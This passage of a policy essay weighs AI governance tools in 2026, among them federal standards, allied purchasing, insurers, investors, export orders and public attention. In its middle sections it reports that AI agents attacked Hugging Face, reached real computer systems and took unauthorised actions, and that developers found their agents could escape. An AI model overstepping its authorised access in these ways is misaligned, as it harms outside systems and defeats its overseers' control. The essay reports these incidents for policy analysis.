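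Such a standard could affect every stage, from training to internal use, but nobody yet knows how to set its thresholds. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can update standards as the technology changes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed an OpenAI proposal in June and found that it explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or assess companies. If Congress fixed a threshold now, a developer could pass a poor test and claim that its model met a federal safety standard. Companies would also supply much of the expertise, as they do on Europe's standards committees.

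### Buying together with allies

Pooling purchases among allied governments is the least developed of these ideas. Brundage and colleagues come closest to it when they propose that several governments endorse common auditing standards and help choose the board that oversees the auditors. Governments have bought together before, as in 2020, when the European Commission negotiated vaccine purchases for all the EU's member states.

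If allied governments bought twice as much from Anthropic as US agencies do, and all of them demanded the same audit, the combined business would be worth about $775 million a year to the company. This figure uses the earlier estimates and counts the same private sales as before. Anthropic would then accept the audit and delays of up to three months instead of one. It would still refuse a three-month halt to training, which would cost $1 billion according to the earlier table.

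The allies would first have to agree on terms. The Pentagon wants fewer limits on use, while the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to reduce risks such as cyberattacks. The allies would also have to trust the United States to let them use what they bought. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's top models in June 2026, the ban covered allied officials too.

### Cloud companies, insurers and investors

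Tillipman expects contractors to pass the government's demands up to the companies whose models they use, even where no clause requires it, because a false statement about compliance can cost them triple damages. A cloud company could in principle also influence training, since developers rent its computers, but Amazon and Google have their own reasons to resist. Hegseth's ban on commercial business with Anthropic, which relied on contractors to enforce it, shows how easily a government could misuse its leverage over contractors.

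Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, and to require developers that sell to agencies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers might then charge less for audited models. This would mostly affect deployment, because insurers can price losses from products in use more easily than losses from an unprecedented accident during training, a distinction Brundage and colleagues also make.

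Investors can influence anything the board controls, but they also profit from faster releases. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day even though its prospectus had disclosed break-ins by its models. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives directors no obvious reason to expect investors to punish such incidents.

### What moved developers in 2026

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, its next flagship model, until it had stronger safeguards. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" hacking level in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and that a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

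After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, although Astra had not been involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says staff used the time to better isolate training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. That day OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that had committed it to slowing down.

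Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test. In a fourth, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. After these incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused the models' higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the paused training had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

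Outsiders learned of this pause late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Some of the company's security work began before the incidents became public. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April.

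OpenAI's own voluntary policy therefore contributed to the Astra slowdown. The law may have added pressure, because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Neither company is known to have cited the law as a reason. There is no well-known evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, the NIST framework or a contract term contributed to either pause. The companies had discovered that their own agents could escape, which was reason enough to stop.

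Unlike these instruments, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June was compulsory for Anthropic. The order's ban on foreign users, which led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, also covered its non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). It appears to be the only federal measure of 2026 that restricted who could use a frontier model inside the company that built it.

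The order relied on export controls, not on a standard or contract term. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, and outsiders couldn't tell what would have made the models acceptable. In August the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter in which senators asked what process and standards the administration used. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute.

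### Does public attention help?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers one explanation for why the official instruments were so weak. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. His main finding, stated in chapter 7, is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence business managers have over its rules. When few people are watching, politicians tend to defer to the managers' expertise. American Affairs cites supporting evidence from Mark Smith, who examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying groups, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

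Others would rather keep AI safety out of political fights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest. Tillipman sees another advantage in quiet procedures, because industry figures could derail a signing ceremony with a few phone calls but would find it much harder to fight thousands of separate contract terms.

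| Date in 2026 | Event | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic holds back Mythos, and the White House considers reviewing models before release | No |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's top models | Yes, but only Anthropic |
| 21 July to 4 August | OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute disclose that agents acted without permission | No |
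| 3 August | The White House finalises its voluntary tests | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| 16 October | Agencies publish guidance on training and testing incidents | No |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | No |
| 10 November | Gottheimer introduces mandatory NSA reviews | Only if Congress passes the bill |

The events of the spring fit Culpepper's account well. The draft order would have given the government 90 days of access to new models, but its signing was called off in May, and twelve days later the president signed a version with 30. Industry also softened GSA's contract clause, in a process that few voters would have followed. The export order fits less well, since the government acted harshly against a business after little public debate. But the order targeted a single company, which some business leaders opposed, whereas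 Culpepper was writing about rules that businesses resist together.

After July, attention grew and the administration acted more often, though its accord and its October guidance were both voluntary. Congress went further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. More than two dozen House members had joined a new AI safety caucus. None of the main frontier bills had become law by early December, so it is too early to say whether the added attention has overcome industry opposition or only led to more bills.

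Public attention can also go to the wrong problem. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht doubts that politicisation will help AI safety, because AI politics will be "about politics, not AI". The election gives him some support. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres, which may protect local water and electricity but don't require developers to test their models.

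Working quietly didn't protect CAISSI from the White House, and Congress waited until August, after the incidents, to ask why the centre had stopped publishing. An expert body probably needs a period of public anger to win a budget and legal independence before it can work without political conflict. Culpepper's later research with Taeku Lee similarly finds that corporate scandals can mobilise people against business power (reported in Grossmann 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*). An interviewer at the Kellogg Institute objected that Culpepper's remedy gives a lot of power to bureaucratic elites. That worry applies strongly to a reviewer such as the NSA, which works in secret.

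The anger may fade before Congress acts. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a mandatory testing law that Trump opposed would need the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.
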